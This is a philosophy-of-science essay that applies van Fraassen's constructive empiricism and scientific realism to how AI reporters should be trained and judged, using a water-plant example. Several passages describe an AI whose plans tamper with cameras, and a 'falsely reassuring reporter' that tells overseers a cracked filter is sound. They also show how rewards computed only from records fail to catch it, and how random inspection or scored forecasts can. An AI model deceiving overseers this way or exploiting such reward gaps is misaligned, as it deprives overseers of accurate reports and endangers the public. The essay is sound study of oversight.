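# Constructive empiricism and scientific realism as targets for AI reports

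## Two views of what science aims at, and the question they raise for AI reports

Constructive empiricism is the view that science aims only at theories that are right about what people can observe. Scientific realism is the view that science also aims at the truth about things nobody can observe, such as atoms. The two views raise a question about AI systems, which may have information about the world that the people responsible for them cannot check. Does a good report from such a system only need to agree with everything those people can see, or must it also be right about what they cannot see?

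*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes how the gap could open. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for a plan whose predicted footage looks good to them. Some plans would look good only because they involve tampering with the cameras. The model's internal workings may contain the information that tampering took place, even though nothing on the screen shows it. Philosophers of science had already spent decades studying the distinction this case illustrates, between being right about what people can observe and being right altogether.

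### The two definitions

In *The scientific image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) defined constructive empiricism as a view about what science aims at and what accepting a theory involves. He wrote that "Science aims to give us theories which are empirically adequate", and that accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate when everything it says about actual observable things and events, past, present and future, is true. The realism he opposes sets a stronger standard for both aim and acceptance. It holds that science aims to give "a literally true story of what the world is like", and that accepting a theory involves believing it is true.

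"Observable" here means what a member of our community would perceive without instruments if they were there in the right circumstances, whether or not anyone ever does. In the examples Votsis (2025) gives in *Grounded empiricism*, fish in the Mariana Trench are observable and atoms are not. A crater on Jupiter's moon Europa is also observable, because a person who got close enough would presumably see it without the instruments astronomers now need to detect it.

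The two views can describe the same laboratory work differently. A realist would say that Robert Millikan found out something about electrons when he measured the electron's charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen holds that Millikan filled in a value that atomic theory had left blank, and in doing so discovered a regularity in the observable world.

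Van Fraassen concedes that believing a theory is empirically adequate already goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody will ever measure everything that could be measured. But believing the theory is true goes further, and he thinks one can make sense of everything scientists do without that extra step. He is arguing that empirical adequacy is a sufficient aim for science. Whether it is also sufficient for an AI's reports is a separate question, because people who rely on a report may need to know things that scientific practice can leave open.

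### Hidden things may exist, and anyone may believe in them

In constructive empiricism, van Fraassen reads scientific theories literally. He requires a theory's claims to be genuine statements, true or false. An interpreter may elaborate on what a thing is but may not explain away the claim that it exists. A theory that says there are electrons is false if there are none. Van Fraassen neither denies that electrons exist nor treats talk of electrons as shorthand for talk of dials and sparks, though his view is easily mistaken for either position.

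His later paper *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) uses light as its example. People see lit tables and walls but not the light itself. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a demonstration in which a lamp shines into a box without striking anything inside. A viewer looking in sees blackness until a lever moves an object into the beam, and then the object is bright. The ancient atomists said that light consists of very small, fast particles. Aristotle said that it is a condition of the medium between the eye and the object, not a thing that travels. Read literally, these accounts contradict each other about what exists. A person could still agree that the particle theory fitted the familiar phenomena and stay undecided about whether light was a thing at all.

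This literal reading separates van Fraassen from two older schools. Logical positivists tied a statement's meaning to the observations that would verify it, and wanted to remove theoretical terms from science or translate them into statements about observations. Instrumentalists treat theories as devices for linking one observation to another, and hidden entities as convenient fictions. Both schools make a theory's claims weaker than they seem. A. J. Ayer, himself once a leading positivist, wrote in his London Review of Books review of *The Scientific Image* that van Fraassen had taken a "much less common and indeed rather surprising" course: he read a theory's claims literally but dropped the demand that whoever accepts the theory must believe it. On van Fraassen's reading, an AI report could get all the observations right and still be wrong about whether "there are parasites in the water",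 which would be impossible if that sentence meant no more than a set of expected observations.

The doctrine also doesn't prescribe what individuals should believe. It defines success in science, which may differ from a scientist's own aim, such as fame. Van Fraassen calls a person who believes the science she accepts to be true a scientific gnostic. A scientific agnostic believes it to be empirically adequate but doesn't believe that it is true or that it is false. A constructive empiricist can be either. Van Fraassen calls the gnostic's additional beliefs "supererogatory", meaning that they go beyond what science requires, and he respects the rationality of people who hold them.

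Chakravartty and van Fraassen (2018), in *What is Scientific Realism?*, test this with two invented philosophers, Raoul the realist and Antiny the constructive empiricist. Both listen to an eminent scientist set out current theory, including its unobservable entities, and both believe all of it. They differ only in what they say about that belief. Raoul thinks the successes of science would be a miracle if the theories were false. Antiny calls his belief a permissible leap of faith, and adds that it would not bother him very much if useful fictions had produced the same successes. Anjan Chakravartty, the realist in the exchange, rejects this classification. He holds that believing in some unobservable things is what makes someone a realist, so he counts Antiny as one. For him, the antirealist is Antiny's sister Anandi, who shares Antiny's views on rationality but is agnostic about unobservable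 things.

Common usage favours Chakravartty's definition of scientific realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* lists several definitions based on the idea that our best theories yield knowledge of unobservable things, and gives the definition by aims as another way to think of the position. Chakravartty grants that part of the disagreement is about how to use a word. Van Fraassen's definition by aims is more useful for AI reports, because whoever trains a system has to decide what counts as a successful answer, and that choice is separate from what anyone goes on to believe.

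### Speaking from within a theory

For van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to use it in practice. A person who accepts a theory interprets new phenomena using its concepts, designs experiments by it, and bets that it can account for whatever they find. Acceptance comes in degrees, and someone who accepts a theory strongly will answer questions in its terms with full authority. An agnostic physicist can therefore spend a whole lecture seriously explaining spectra by the behaviour of electrons without believing that electrons exist.

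Several critics, including Simon Blackburn and Paul Horwich, doubt that relying on a theory this thoroughly is any different from believing it. If belief is a disposition to act and speak in certain ways, then someone who relies on the theory in this way already believes it. Van Fraassen answers that a theory could be right about everything observable and still be false, and that anyone who realises this can believe the theory is adequate without believing it is true.

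In *Reconstructed Empiricism*, Dellsén looks to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen for a firmer separation between belief and acceptance. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of treating it as given in some context. A defence lawyer can accept her client's innocence for the purposes of the trial while feeling sure that he did it. This separates the two attitudes, but acceptance then no longer guarantees even the limited belief that van Fraassen built into it. Dellsén imagines a religious biologist who accepts natural selection in Cohen's sense, using it as a premise in all her scientific work, but cannot bring herself to believe even what it says about observable things.

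The objection applies only to the claim, in van Fraassen's definition of acceptance, that the belief always comes with the commitment. People can still use a theory fluently without endorsing all of it. The same point holds for machines, whether or not they have beliefs. An AI may talk fluently about bacteria and toxins because its training rewarded true answers about them, or because such talk went along with correct predictions of what people would see, and its fluency would be the same either way.

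### Three targets for a report

Applying the doctrine to AI reports is an imperfect analogy. Van Fraassen interprets an existing practice, and he judges his interpretation by how well it makes sense of that practice. Developers choose the aim of an AI's training, so nobody has to interpret it in this way. Even if constructive empiricism is right about science, that would not show that developers should choose the modest aim. They could also mix aims in a way he does not allow for science, for example by seeking truth about observable things and about a handful of dangerous microbes. He accepts that science may have aims besides empirical adequacy, but he insists that truth about the unobservable is not one of them (Mohler and Monton 2025, *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*).

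With that caveat, a few terms are needed. The reporter is the AI, or the part of one, that answers questions about the world. An overseer is a person, or a person with tools, who judges the answers and acts on them. A target is the standard a report has to meet, and there are three to compare:

- Fit to the record is the weakest. The report agrees with what the overseers' eyes and instruments have registered or will register.
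- Truth about observables is van Fraassen's standard applied to reports. The report is right about everything observable, seen or unseen.
- Truth about everything is the realist's standard. The report is also right about unobservable things.

A report meets any of these targets if its answers to the overseers' questions are correct by that target's standard, even if it doesn't list every fact in the world. A report that meets one target also meets the weaker ones, as long as the record consists of readings, such as "the gauge showed 4". If overseers take the record to include the value of whatever the gauge is supposed to measure, a broken gauge can make a true report conflict with the record.

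Fit to the record includes fit to future entries, because fitting only the entries made so far would be an even weaker standard. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme argues that everyone who invested got back 144% two years later, and that only elaborate theorising about hidden finances could suggest a different future. The spokesman calls this empiricism, but it is not van Fraassen's kind, since a missed payment next year is as observable as a payment made last year.

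### The water plant

Suppose the dashboard at a town's water plant reads "clear", and the water does look clear. Behind a wall, a filter's housing is cracked. Anyone who took the wall down would see the crack, but nobody has. Parasites too small to see with the naked eye have got through the damaged filter into the supply, and nobody tests for them. A week later, people in the town fall ill.

| Fact | Standing | Fit to the record | Truth about observables | Truth about everything |
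|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dashboard reads "clear" | Recorded | Must get it right | Must get it right | Must get it right |
| The filter housing has a crack | Observable but unseen | Free to get it wrong while the wall stays up | Must get it right | Must get it right |
| Parasites are in the water | Unobservable without instruments | Free to get it wrong while nobody tests | Free to get it wrong | Must get it right |
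| People fall ill a week later | Observable later | Must get it right if the cases reach the overseers | Must get it right | Must get it right |

Suppose the overseers ask whether the filter is sound and whether the water is safe, and the reporter answers yes to both. Nothing on record that day contradicts either answer. The record may never contradict the answer about the filter, because it won't include the crack unless somebody opens the wall. It will contradict the answer about safety only when news of the illness reaches the plant, after people have drunk the water. By the standard of truth about observables, both answers are wrong immediately, because the crack is observable and so are the people who will be sick in a week.

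Suppose a better reporter says that the housing has a crack, that people will fall ill, and that the cause is a chemical leaching from the broken part. It is right about the crack and the illness but wrong about the cause, which is a parasite. If nobody ever tests or treats the water in a way that would tell a chemical from a parasite, the reporter may be right about every observable event that ever occurs, and so fully meet van Fraassen's standard. Its mistake could still matter a lot to a plant manager deciding whether to tell the town to boil its water, since boiling kills parasites but does not remove most chemicals.

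An overseer who hears about the crack and the coming illness may suspect parasites on her own account, just as a scientific gnostic believes in electrons. But if the target is truth about observables, she has to reach that conclusion by her own reasoning, because training rewarded the reporter for naming the right cause only where that helped it predict what people would see.

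## What empirical adequacy requires, and what a reward can check

Van Fraassen first describes empirical adequacy roughly, as being right about everything observable. His exact definition shows more clearly how much the standard covers. This matters for training an AI because developers need records to compute a reward, and nobody will ever record most of what the standard covers.

### Theories as families of models

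Van Fraassen identifies a theory with a family of models, whereas the logical positivists identified it with a set of sentences in a formal language. His approach is known as the semantic view of theories. A model is one way the world could be if the theory were true. Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, uses Newtonian mechanics as an example. Each of its models contains bodies with sizes, masses and positions, the forces acting on them, and an account of how they move. Hricko admits that the contrast with the positivists may be smaller than it looks, since anyone who presents a model still has to describe it in some language.

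Some parts of each model represent observable things, and van Fraassen calls these the model's empirical substructures. In Newton's theory every body has a true motion through absolute space, which nobody can observe directly. People observe apparent motions, such as a planet's motion relative to the earth, and a model represents these as differences between true motions. If one model has the planet moving at 30 kilometres a second and the earth at 20 in the same direction, only the difference of 10 belongs to an empirical substructure. A model with speeds of 35 and 25 has the same difference, so observing the two bodies' relative motion could never favour one model over the other. This is a simple case of underdetermination, in which rival accounts fit the same observations equally well.

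Van Fraassen uses "appearances" for the structures that experimental and measurement reports can describe. A theory is empirically adequate if at least one of its models has empirical substructures that match all the appearances. He means an isomorphism, in which the parts of the two structures pair off one to one and the same relations hold among matching parts. He also says that the appearances can then be "embedded" in the model.

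Empirical adequacy requires a single model that fits all the appearances. At the water plant, a model with a sound filter fits the dashboard reading of "clear", and a model with a cracked filter fits the fact that people fall ill a week later. Someone who used the first model to answer questions about the dashboard and the second to answer questions about the illness could answer every question without having a single model that fits both observations.

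Embedding also helps van Fraassen with a puzzle that Michael Friedman raised in 1982. According to chemistry, a jar of water is a collection of molecules, so believing in the jar of water seems to require believing in molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that embedding arguably removes the difficulty. A person who thinks chemistry is empirically adequate believes that jars of water and everything else observable fit somewhere inside the structure that chemistry describes, but need not believe that the rest of the structure corresponds to anything.

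In a 2008 book, van Fraassen separates phenomena, the observable things and events themselves, from appearances, the contents of measurement outcomes. He had come to think that his earlier work conflated the two. At the plant, the water in the tank is a phenomenon and the dashboard's "clear" is an appearance. If the sensor is faulty, the dashboard can still show "clear" while the water gets worse.

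### What nobody will ever record

By all appearances van Fraassen means all of them in the history of the universe, whether or not anyone makes the observation. Hricko discusses his example of a colony of bacteria in Antarctica during twelve hours several million years before there were human beings. The colony held some number of bacteria at the start and some number at each later moment. Either that series of numbers is among the empirical substructures of one of the theory's models or it isn't, so there is a fact about whether the colony's growth fits the theory, although nobody was there to count. (Bacteria are an odd choice, being too small to see one by one, but the same goes for a rockfall or a shoal of fish.)

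Van Fraassen's standard covers only observable events that actually happen. A stronger standard, modal empirical adequacy, would also cover observable events that could have happened but didn't. A reporter could therefore meet van Fraassen's standard and still be wrong about what would have happened if the plant manager had closed a valve that she left open.

As Richard Healey has pointed out, scientists know that some of their best theories fail to account for all the phenomena in their domain. Such theories are not empirically adequate, but scientists go on using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on van Fraassen's behalf that a scientist can accept a theory to a high degree if she thinks it fits most of what is observable. Developers would presumably accept a similar standard for an AI reporter, but they would still want to know where it makes mistakes, and a record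 can reveal mistakes only about things that somebody looked at.

### The case for stopping at the observed

One familiar argument against realism starts from underdetermination. Every theory has rivals that agree with it about everything observable and differ about the rest. The evidence supports them all equally, the argument goes, so nobody is entitled to believe any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises constructive empiricists not to use this argument. Van Fraassen has a permissive view of rationality, on which people may believe more than their evidence compels them to believe as long as they stay coherent. The argument also proves too much, as Gideon Rosen showed in 1994 with a pair of hypotheses about a theory:

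- It is adequate to all observable phenomena, past, present and future.
- It is adequate to all phenomena observed so far.

Current evidence fits both hypotheses equally well. If such a tie rules out belief, it also rules out belief in empirical adequacy, which van Fraassen considers part of accepting a theory.

Asay and Bordner, in *A Modest Defense of Manifestationalism*, turn one of van Fraassen's arguments against him. He wrote in 1985 that believing a theory true, and not just empirically adequate, adds nothing that experience could ever test, and he called the addition "empty strutting and posturing". Asay and Bordner replace "true" with "empirically adequate", and "empirically adequate" with "right about everything anyone ever observes". The argument works as well as before, because nobody will ever test what a theory implies about a rock that no one visits or photographs.

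These arguments seem to lead to what Peter Railton called manifestationalism, the view that science aims only at theories that are right about what people actually observe. Its most defensible form includes future observations as well as past and present ones, so it is the philosophical counterpart of fit to the record. Asay and Bordner knew of nobody who had ever endorsed it.

The reason comes mostly from an example of Rosen's. An archaeologist has a theory that fits all the evidence so far about Etruscan urns. Only she may dig at the last unexplored site, and she could also destroy it. Digging may turn up an urn that refutes her theory, but if she destroys the site, the theory will be right about all the urns anyone observes. Manifestationalism seems to favour destroying the site, which no real scientist would do. Under van Fraassen's standard, the theory must be right about the buried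 urns whether or not anyone sees them, so destroying them gains her nothing.

Monton and van Fraassen (2003), in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism*, argue more generally that if science aimed only to match what people observe, scientists would have no scientific reason to do an experiment that produces something nobody has seen before, but good scientists do such experiments all the time. Monton and van Fraassen describe a range of possible aims, from being right about what someone is observing at this moment to having true theories. They place constructive empiricism at the point where empiricist modesty, which favours the first end, balances the success of bold theorising, which favours the second.

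Asay and Bordner think Rosen misdescribes the archaeologist's position. She can't know that her theory fits everything ever observed, because if there are buried urns, the people who made them saw them. Destroying the site wouldn't end observation either, since she would observe other things instead. And she aims to end up with an adequate theory, whichever one that is, so she doesn't need to protect her current one. Their main reply is that the aim of an activity isn't a motive. Checkmate is the aim of chess, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to play. Fitting the observations could likewise be what counts as success in science without settling whether the archaeologist should dig, which depends on whether she wants to know what is down there.

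In *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, Dellsén allows that they may be right about what she should do. But he replies that, on manifestationalism, destroying the site would still make success more likely.

Dellsén's answer has more force for an AI trained by reward than for archaeologists. An archaeologist's curiosity is separate from the standard her theory has to meet, and training may not give an AI anything like that curiosity. Training pushes an AI towards whatever raises the reward. If the reward measures agreement with the record, and the AI's answers influence what goes into the record, then "the housing is sound, leave the wall up" scores highly whether or not there is a crack behind the wall.

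Constructive empiricism faces a version of the same objection, which Monton and van Fraassen take up from James Ladyman. Scientists could create laboratory conditions that have never occurred and otherwise never would. If they don't do the experiment, there is no such phenomenon for their theory to get wrong. Monton and van Fraassen reply that doing the experiment makes the phenomenon actual, and a theory that predicts it correctly is empirically stronger as a result. They add that scientists compete, and that a new phenomenon is a good way to challenge a rival's theory. Laboratory results also rule out hypotheses about how things happen in nature. These are sensible reasons to experiment, but the first two appeal to empirical strength and to beating rivals, which are goods beyond empirical adequacy.

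Hricko holds that science has several aims, none of them primary, including making new observations and producing new phenomena. The archaeologist then has a reason to dig however adequacy is defined, so Hricko can define it by what people observe, past, present and future. His argument for this definition uses the philosopher Hasok Chang's notion of an operational ideal, a goal that people may never reach but that changes what they do, such as a virus test with no false negatives. Scientists can work towards fitting more and more observations by making predictions and testing them. But Hricko argues that they can do nothing to get closer to fitting phenomena that nobody will ever observe, because they will never have anything to compare the theory with.

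This seems right as an account of what people can check, and it applies directly to rewards. It is less convincing as a reason to lower the target. By Hricko's standard, whether "the housing is sound" counts as a mistake depends on whether somebody later opens the wall, but the parasites get through the crack either way. Overseers can also open a few walls at random and count how often the reporter was right. For anyone who accepts inductive reasoning, that count is evidence about the other walls, though Hricko, following van Fraassen, is sceptical of induction.

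### What grounded empiricism changes

Votsis keeps the empiricist's aim of being right about the observable but widens what counts. In his "grounded empiricism", a thing is observable if some community has a credible detector that can register it, and the detector may be an eye, an instrument or part of an artificial agent. A credible detector gives similar outputs for similar things and different outputs for things that differ enough within its range, and its outputs help people to predict the world and act in it. Atoms pass this test, and so would the parasites in the water. (Whether instruments really extend observation in this way is a dispute of its own.)

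Votsis's sense of "observable" covers more things, but something can be observable in this sense without anyone having observed it. Parasites in water that nobody tests now count as observable, even though they are still not on record. A reporter that has to be right about everything observable in this sense therefore has to be right about more things that no entry in the record will confirm or contradict.

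His conditions also help us judge which records deserve trust. An instrument that produced an image of concentric circles whatever anyone put under it would give similar outputs for similar things, but it would fail the requirement to give different outputs when things differ. A stuck sensor fails in the same way, so overseers who look at its dashboard have observed the word "clear" but nothing about the water.

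Some underdetermination remains after the change. Votsis grants that even complete evidence about everything detectable may not settle which of a theory's undetectable entities are real.

### What a reward computed from records enforces

A reward computed from records directly enforces only fit to those records. Van Fraassen's target, empirical adequacy, requires more even for observable things, because it includes those nobody recorded. Training may still produce a reporter that is right about unseen things, since being right about them often helps predict what people will see. But the reward alone does not distinguish that reporter from one that fits the records and is wrong about what nobody observes.

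The water plant example illustrates this numerically if the sensor behind the dashboard might be stuck. The overseers initially assign probability 0.9 to everything being fine and 0.1 to the filter being cracked and the sensor stuck. The dashboard reads "clear" with probability 0.99 in both cases.

Evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of "all fine". A "clear" reading multiplies them by 0.99/0.99, or 1, so they stay at 9 to 1. A thousand such readings also leave them unchanged, as long as each reading is equally probable under both hypotheses. Votsis counts an observation as informative about a claim only if it raises the claim's probability, and by that measure the dashboard's "clear" readings are uninformative about whether the filter is sound. An overseer might prefer "all fine" because it is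 simpler, but that preference belongs in the starting odds, and the readings don't support it.

Suppose the filter really is cracked. An honest reporter tells the overseers about the crack and the stuck sensor, while a falsely reassuring one tells them that all is fine. The overseers turn each answer into a forecast of the dashboard and grade it with a log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual reading. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones score lower. Both answers lead to the same forecast, 0.99 for "clear", so both reporters score about −0.01 on a day when the dashboard reads "clear" and about −4.61 on a day when it doesn't. Each can expect a total of about −56 over a thousand days, and their totals will be identical whatever the dashboard reads. Training on this score would therefore not tend to make the falsely reassuring reporter honest.

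An easy check can help detect a cracked filter. The water looks clear in the tank, but a jar of it held up to a strong light may look faintly cloudy. Suppose the probability of cloudiness in the jar is 0.05 if all is fine and 0.8 if the filter is cracked.

| | All fine | Filter cracked, sensor stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the dashboard reads "clear" | 0.99 | 0.99 |
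| Probability after "clear" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the jar is cloudy | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Probability after "clear" and a cloudy jar | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Probability after "clear" and a clear jar | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A cloudy jar is 16 times as likely with a cracked filter as with a sound one. Seeing one changes the odds from 9 to 1 against a crack to 16 to 9 in favour, a probability of 16/25, or 0.64.

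The jar also separates the two reporters' scores. If it is cloudy, the honest reporter scores −0.22 and the reassuring one −3.00. If it is clear, which happens one time in five with a cracked filter, the reassuring reporter scores −0.05 and the honest one −1.61. Over many jars from a cracked filter, the honest reporter averages −0.50 and the reassuring one −2.41, so the scores would reward honesty about the crack even though no one had opened the wall.

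This works only because the overseers derive the forecast from the answer. If they asked for a separate forecast and scored only that, a reporter could correctly give a cloudy jar a probability of 0.8 and still tell them that the filter was sound.

Random inspection lets a reward cover still more claims. If the plant has 100 filter housings and the overseers open 5 at random after the reporter has answered, a false report that a particular housing is sound has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. As long as the reporter can't predict or influence the choice, it gets the best expected score by being right about all 100. The overseers can therefore reward truth about all the housings using only records of the 5 they open.

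Neither method settles what is making people ill. If the cloudiness comes from silt that passes through the crack, a cloudy jar is equally likely whether the crack has let in parasites or the broken part is leaching a chemical. The jar therefore doesn't change the odds between the two, just as the dashboard alone didn't change the odds on the crack. Opening more housings won't help, because neither the parasites nor the dissolved chemical is visible to the naked eye. The overseers would need a microscope or a laboratory test.

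## Whether instruments or an AI can extend what is observable

Most people would say that a microscope lets the plant's overseers see the parasites. If that counts as observing them, the reporter that blames a chemical for the illness has missed the middle target, truth about observables. If the overseers observe only an image, the reporter may have met that target in full.

Van Fraassen (2005), in *The Day of the Dolphins*, takes the second view. He compares "observable" to "portable" and "breakable". A battle tank isn't portable just because a Hercules transport plane can carry it, and parasites aren't observable just because an instrument can detect them. Each of these words also refers tacitly to us, which for "observable" means the epistemic community, the group that pursues science together and counts its members' observations as shared evidence. Its members are currently human beings,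 but that could change.

Constructive empiricism doesn't depend on drawing the line exactly there. Dellsén calls the line's position a "free parameter" and says that a constructive empiricist could count things seen through reliable, widely available microscopes as observable. Developers who adopted the middle target would have to decide where to draw the line, and therefore which mistakes a reporter may make.

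### Size, distance and microscope eyes

For van Fraassen, a distant object is observable because a person could travel to it, but something as small as a virus is not, because nobody can shrink to the size at which it would be visible. In 1985 the philosopher Paul Churchland objected that this gives too much importance to the accident that people can control where they are but not how big they are, and he called the distinction "only very feebly principled".

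Van Fraassen replied that the line doesn't mark a deep difference between things in the world. It affects what attitude people should take to theories, because experience is their only legitimate source of information about the world. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called that last claim into question in a 2002 book.)

Churchland's objection has more force when the subject is AI reports, because overseers care about what they can check, and van Fraassen's line between observable and unobservable doesn't match that. He would count a crack in a pipe under a riverbed as observable even if the plant will never dig it up, and parasites as unobservable even if a technician with a microscope could look for them this afternoon. The middle target would therefore require the reporter's claims about the crack to be true, but not its claims about the parasites.

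Churchland also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope in place of the left eye. The microscope projects its image onto a retina like ours, and the rest of their nervous system is also like ours. They would say they see viruses. A human who presses her left eye to the viewfinder of an electron microscope is functionally in the same position, yet van Fraassen says she sees only an image.

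Van Fraassen's answer depends on whether we admit the humanoids to our epistemic community. If we do, viruses become observable, because some of us observe them. If we don't, we should treat the humanoids as "reliable indicators of whatever the usual combination of human with electron microscope reliably indicates". They then count as instruments, even though they can talk, and what is observable does not change.

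In the 2005 paper, van Fraassen adds a human example. A detector registers single electrons, and an amplifier passes its signal to an electrode in a man's brain. Biofeedback training conditions him to shout "Bingo" whenever he gets the faint feeling this produces. He is already one of us, and he shouts reliably whenever someone fires an electron gun. But the claim that he observes electrons assumes that the gun emits them and that the detector responds to them. Without that theory, all we have is that someone pulls a trigger and the man shouts, and anyone can observe both without the device.

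Van Fraassen remarks that the argument doesn't need AI, but it applies easily to an AI system. Suppose the system prints "parasites" whenever the plant's sensors show a certain pattern, and people fall ill a week after each printout. The overseers can use the printouts to predict illness without taking a view on whether parasites cause it. For the same reason, the system's success at predicting illness wouldn't show that it observes parasites.

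### A grid too small to see

Ian Hacking, another philosopher of science, defended trust in microscopes with the example of a machine that makes grids of the same shape in many sizes. The smallest grids are invisible to the naked eye, but under a microscope they have the same shape as the larger ones, which anyone can see. Hacking says he knows the microscope is right because we made the grid with that shape, and because microscopes that work by a dozen unrelated physical processes all show the same thing. He asks whether all this could be "some gigantic coincidence".

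Van Fraassen replies that "we made the grid that way" assumes the machine succeeded at sizes too small to see, which is the point in dispute. The agreement among microscopes supports Hacking's conclusion only if persistent similarities must have a true explanation, a premise van Fraassen rejects. His replies show that a person can stay agnostic about the tiny grid without contradicting herself, but not that agnosticism would be sensible for someone whose work depended on the grid.

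Hacking's argument also depends on the microscopes being unrelated. Suppose two cameras watch a room, and each has a 0.1 chance of showing it empty when there is an intruder. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss the intruder is 0.01. If every failure comes from a single computer that handles both feeds, the chance is still 0.1, so the second camera adds nothing. The same problem arises when one AI collects and summarises the readings of all the plant's instruments, because a dozen instruments that agree in its summary may be no stronger evidence than one.

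### Reflections, rainbows and camera feeds

Van Fraassen proposes thinking of instruments as creating new observable phenomena, which theories then have to fit, rather than as revealing a hidden world. Paul Teller (2001), in *Whither Constructive Empiricism?*, finds this plausible for voltmeters and bubble chambers but not for optical microscopes. Someone looking through an optical microscope takes herself to see the paramecium (a single-celled animal) directly, without having to interpret anything. Teller concludes that things seen this way are observable.

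Van Fraassen agrees that this is what the experience is like. But he says that if the microscope is connected to a projector, the same viewer will soon agree that she is looking at an image on the wall. He distinguishes what happens to a person from the judgement she immediately makes about it. For example, someone who trips over a marmot may think it is a cat. In the same way, Teller's confident judgement that he sees a paramecium doesn't settle what is happening in the microscope.

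Van Fraassen uses rainbows to show what else could be happening. A rainbow looks like a coloured arch in a definite place, but two people standing apart see it in different places, so there is no arch. He calls it a public hallucination because a camera captures it too and the angle between sun, cloud and viewer is always 42 degrees. He puts reflections in the same class, although a reflection of a tree, unlike a rainbow, is a picture of a real thing.

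People can tell that the reflection is a picture of the tree because they can look at both and check that the geometric relation between tree, reflection and viewer stays the same as they walk around. Nobody can do this for the paramecium, because nobody can see it without an instrument. A scientist who says that the image is a picture of a paramecium is postulating the kind of geometric relation that someone at the pond can gather evidence for. Van Fraassen allows that the image may well be a picture of something real, and denies only that anyone must believe it is.

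Alspector-Kelly (2004), in *Seeing the unobservable*, argues that if microscopes give people only images, then so do eyes. A person who looks straight at a tree also assumes a relation between the tree, her visual experience and her location, and she can't step outside her experience to check it. Kusch (2015) answers that visual experiences lack some of the features that make rainbows public, since nobody can photograph a visual experience. Van Fraassen goes further and denies that there are inner images to see. These replies make it reasonable to say that people see trees and not images of trees, but Alspector-Kelly still seems right that trusting one's eyes also involves assumptions.

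The comparison with reflections gives a test for a camera feed. While a room is open, an overseer can stand in it with the live feed on her phone. She can see that the door is on the left in both, move a chair and watch it move on the screen, and confirm that a person twice as far from the camera looks half as tall. She is then like someone who can see both the tree and its reflection. After the room is closed, she has only the feed, and a recording of the empty room played on a loop would look the same. She has to assume that the relation she checked earlier still holds, and that assumption fails when someone tampers with the cameras.

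Her position now resembles that of the scientist at the microscope, even though everything in the room is observable and the middle target still requires the reporter to be right about it. Alspector-Kelly's argument doesn't remove her difficulty. Eyes and cameras may both rest on assumptions, but only an overseer who has both can notice when they disagree. A second source protects her even if it is a microscope or another camera rather than the naked eye, as long as whatever corrupted the first source would be unlikely to corrupt the second.

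### Admitting an AI to the community

Van Fraassen wrote in 1985 that encounters with dolphins, extraterrestrials or the products of our own genetic engineering might lead us to widen the epistemic community. An AI is another candidate for membership. Its senses are whatever sensors engineers attach to it, so the boundary between its unaided senses and its instruments is hard to draw. If overseers admitted an AI connected to an electron microscope to this community, viruses would become observable, and engineers could make more things observable by attaching more sensors.

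Dellsén thinks that such cases make van Fraassen's line look arbitrary. If the humanoids observe what is under their built-in microscopes, it is odd to deny that humans observe what is under ordinary ones. The extended mind thesis offers another route to the same conclusion. Andy Clark and David Chalmers claim that a notebook or phone can become part of a person's mind if her access to it is reliable enough. Toon (2014), in *Empiricism for cyborgs*, asks whether realists can use this thesis to defend the idea that instruments extend our senses. What people can observe would then depend on which instruments had become part of them. But an overseer would need some reason to think an AI reliable before counting it as part of her mind.

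William Seager argued that the mere possibility of admitting new members to the community can change what we should believe now. In his example, the science we accept entails that dolphins detect some hidden thing, and we may one day admit dolphins to the community. Since we would then say that some of us observe the thing, Seager concludes that we should already believe in it. Van Fraassen replies that "observable" works like "here". Next July, visitors to Pisa will truthfully say "the Leaning Tower is here", but it doesn't follow that the tower will be where we are now. Likewise, the prospect of one day admitting an AI doesn't make parasites observable today.

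A harder problem arises when admission is certain and imminent. Van Fraassen compares it to a marriage in which two people must merge their opinions into one. Suppose an overseer gives a crack in the filter housing a probability of 0.1 and the AI gives it 0.9. They might agree to settle on 0.5. But van Fraassen holds that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. If the overseer is certain that her probability will be 0.5 after admission, it should be 0.5 now, even though she has learned nothing new about the filter.

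His solution is for the partners to make their shared opinion vaguer. They agree only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, and then go over the evidence together in the hope of narrowing the range. Admitting the AI would therefore make the overseers' opinion about the filter vaguer without telling them whether the filter was cracked. To find out, they would need the same evidence they would have wanted had they kept treating the AI as an instrument.

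### Whether the standard discourages better observation

Dellsén argues that constructive empiricism gives scientists a reason not to improve their powers of observation. They could do so through "epistemic immigration", in which the community admits beings with better senses, or "epistemic upgrading", in which existing members improve their own, perhaps by using new instruments. He imagines a community that could admit beings who perceive electromagnetic fields as easily as humans see light. A theory that was right about everything observable before they joined might be wrong about the fields. Admitting them could therefore turn a successful theory into an unsuccessful one, even though neither the theory nor the fields had changed.

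A realist faces no such risk, because her theory already had to be right about the fields. Actual scientists don't seem worried by it either. If they were, Dellsén says, they would put far more effort into finding the limits of observation and staying within them. He isn't sure that the argument is a serious problem for constructive empiricism, but he sees no easy reply.

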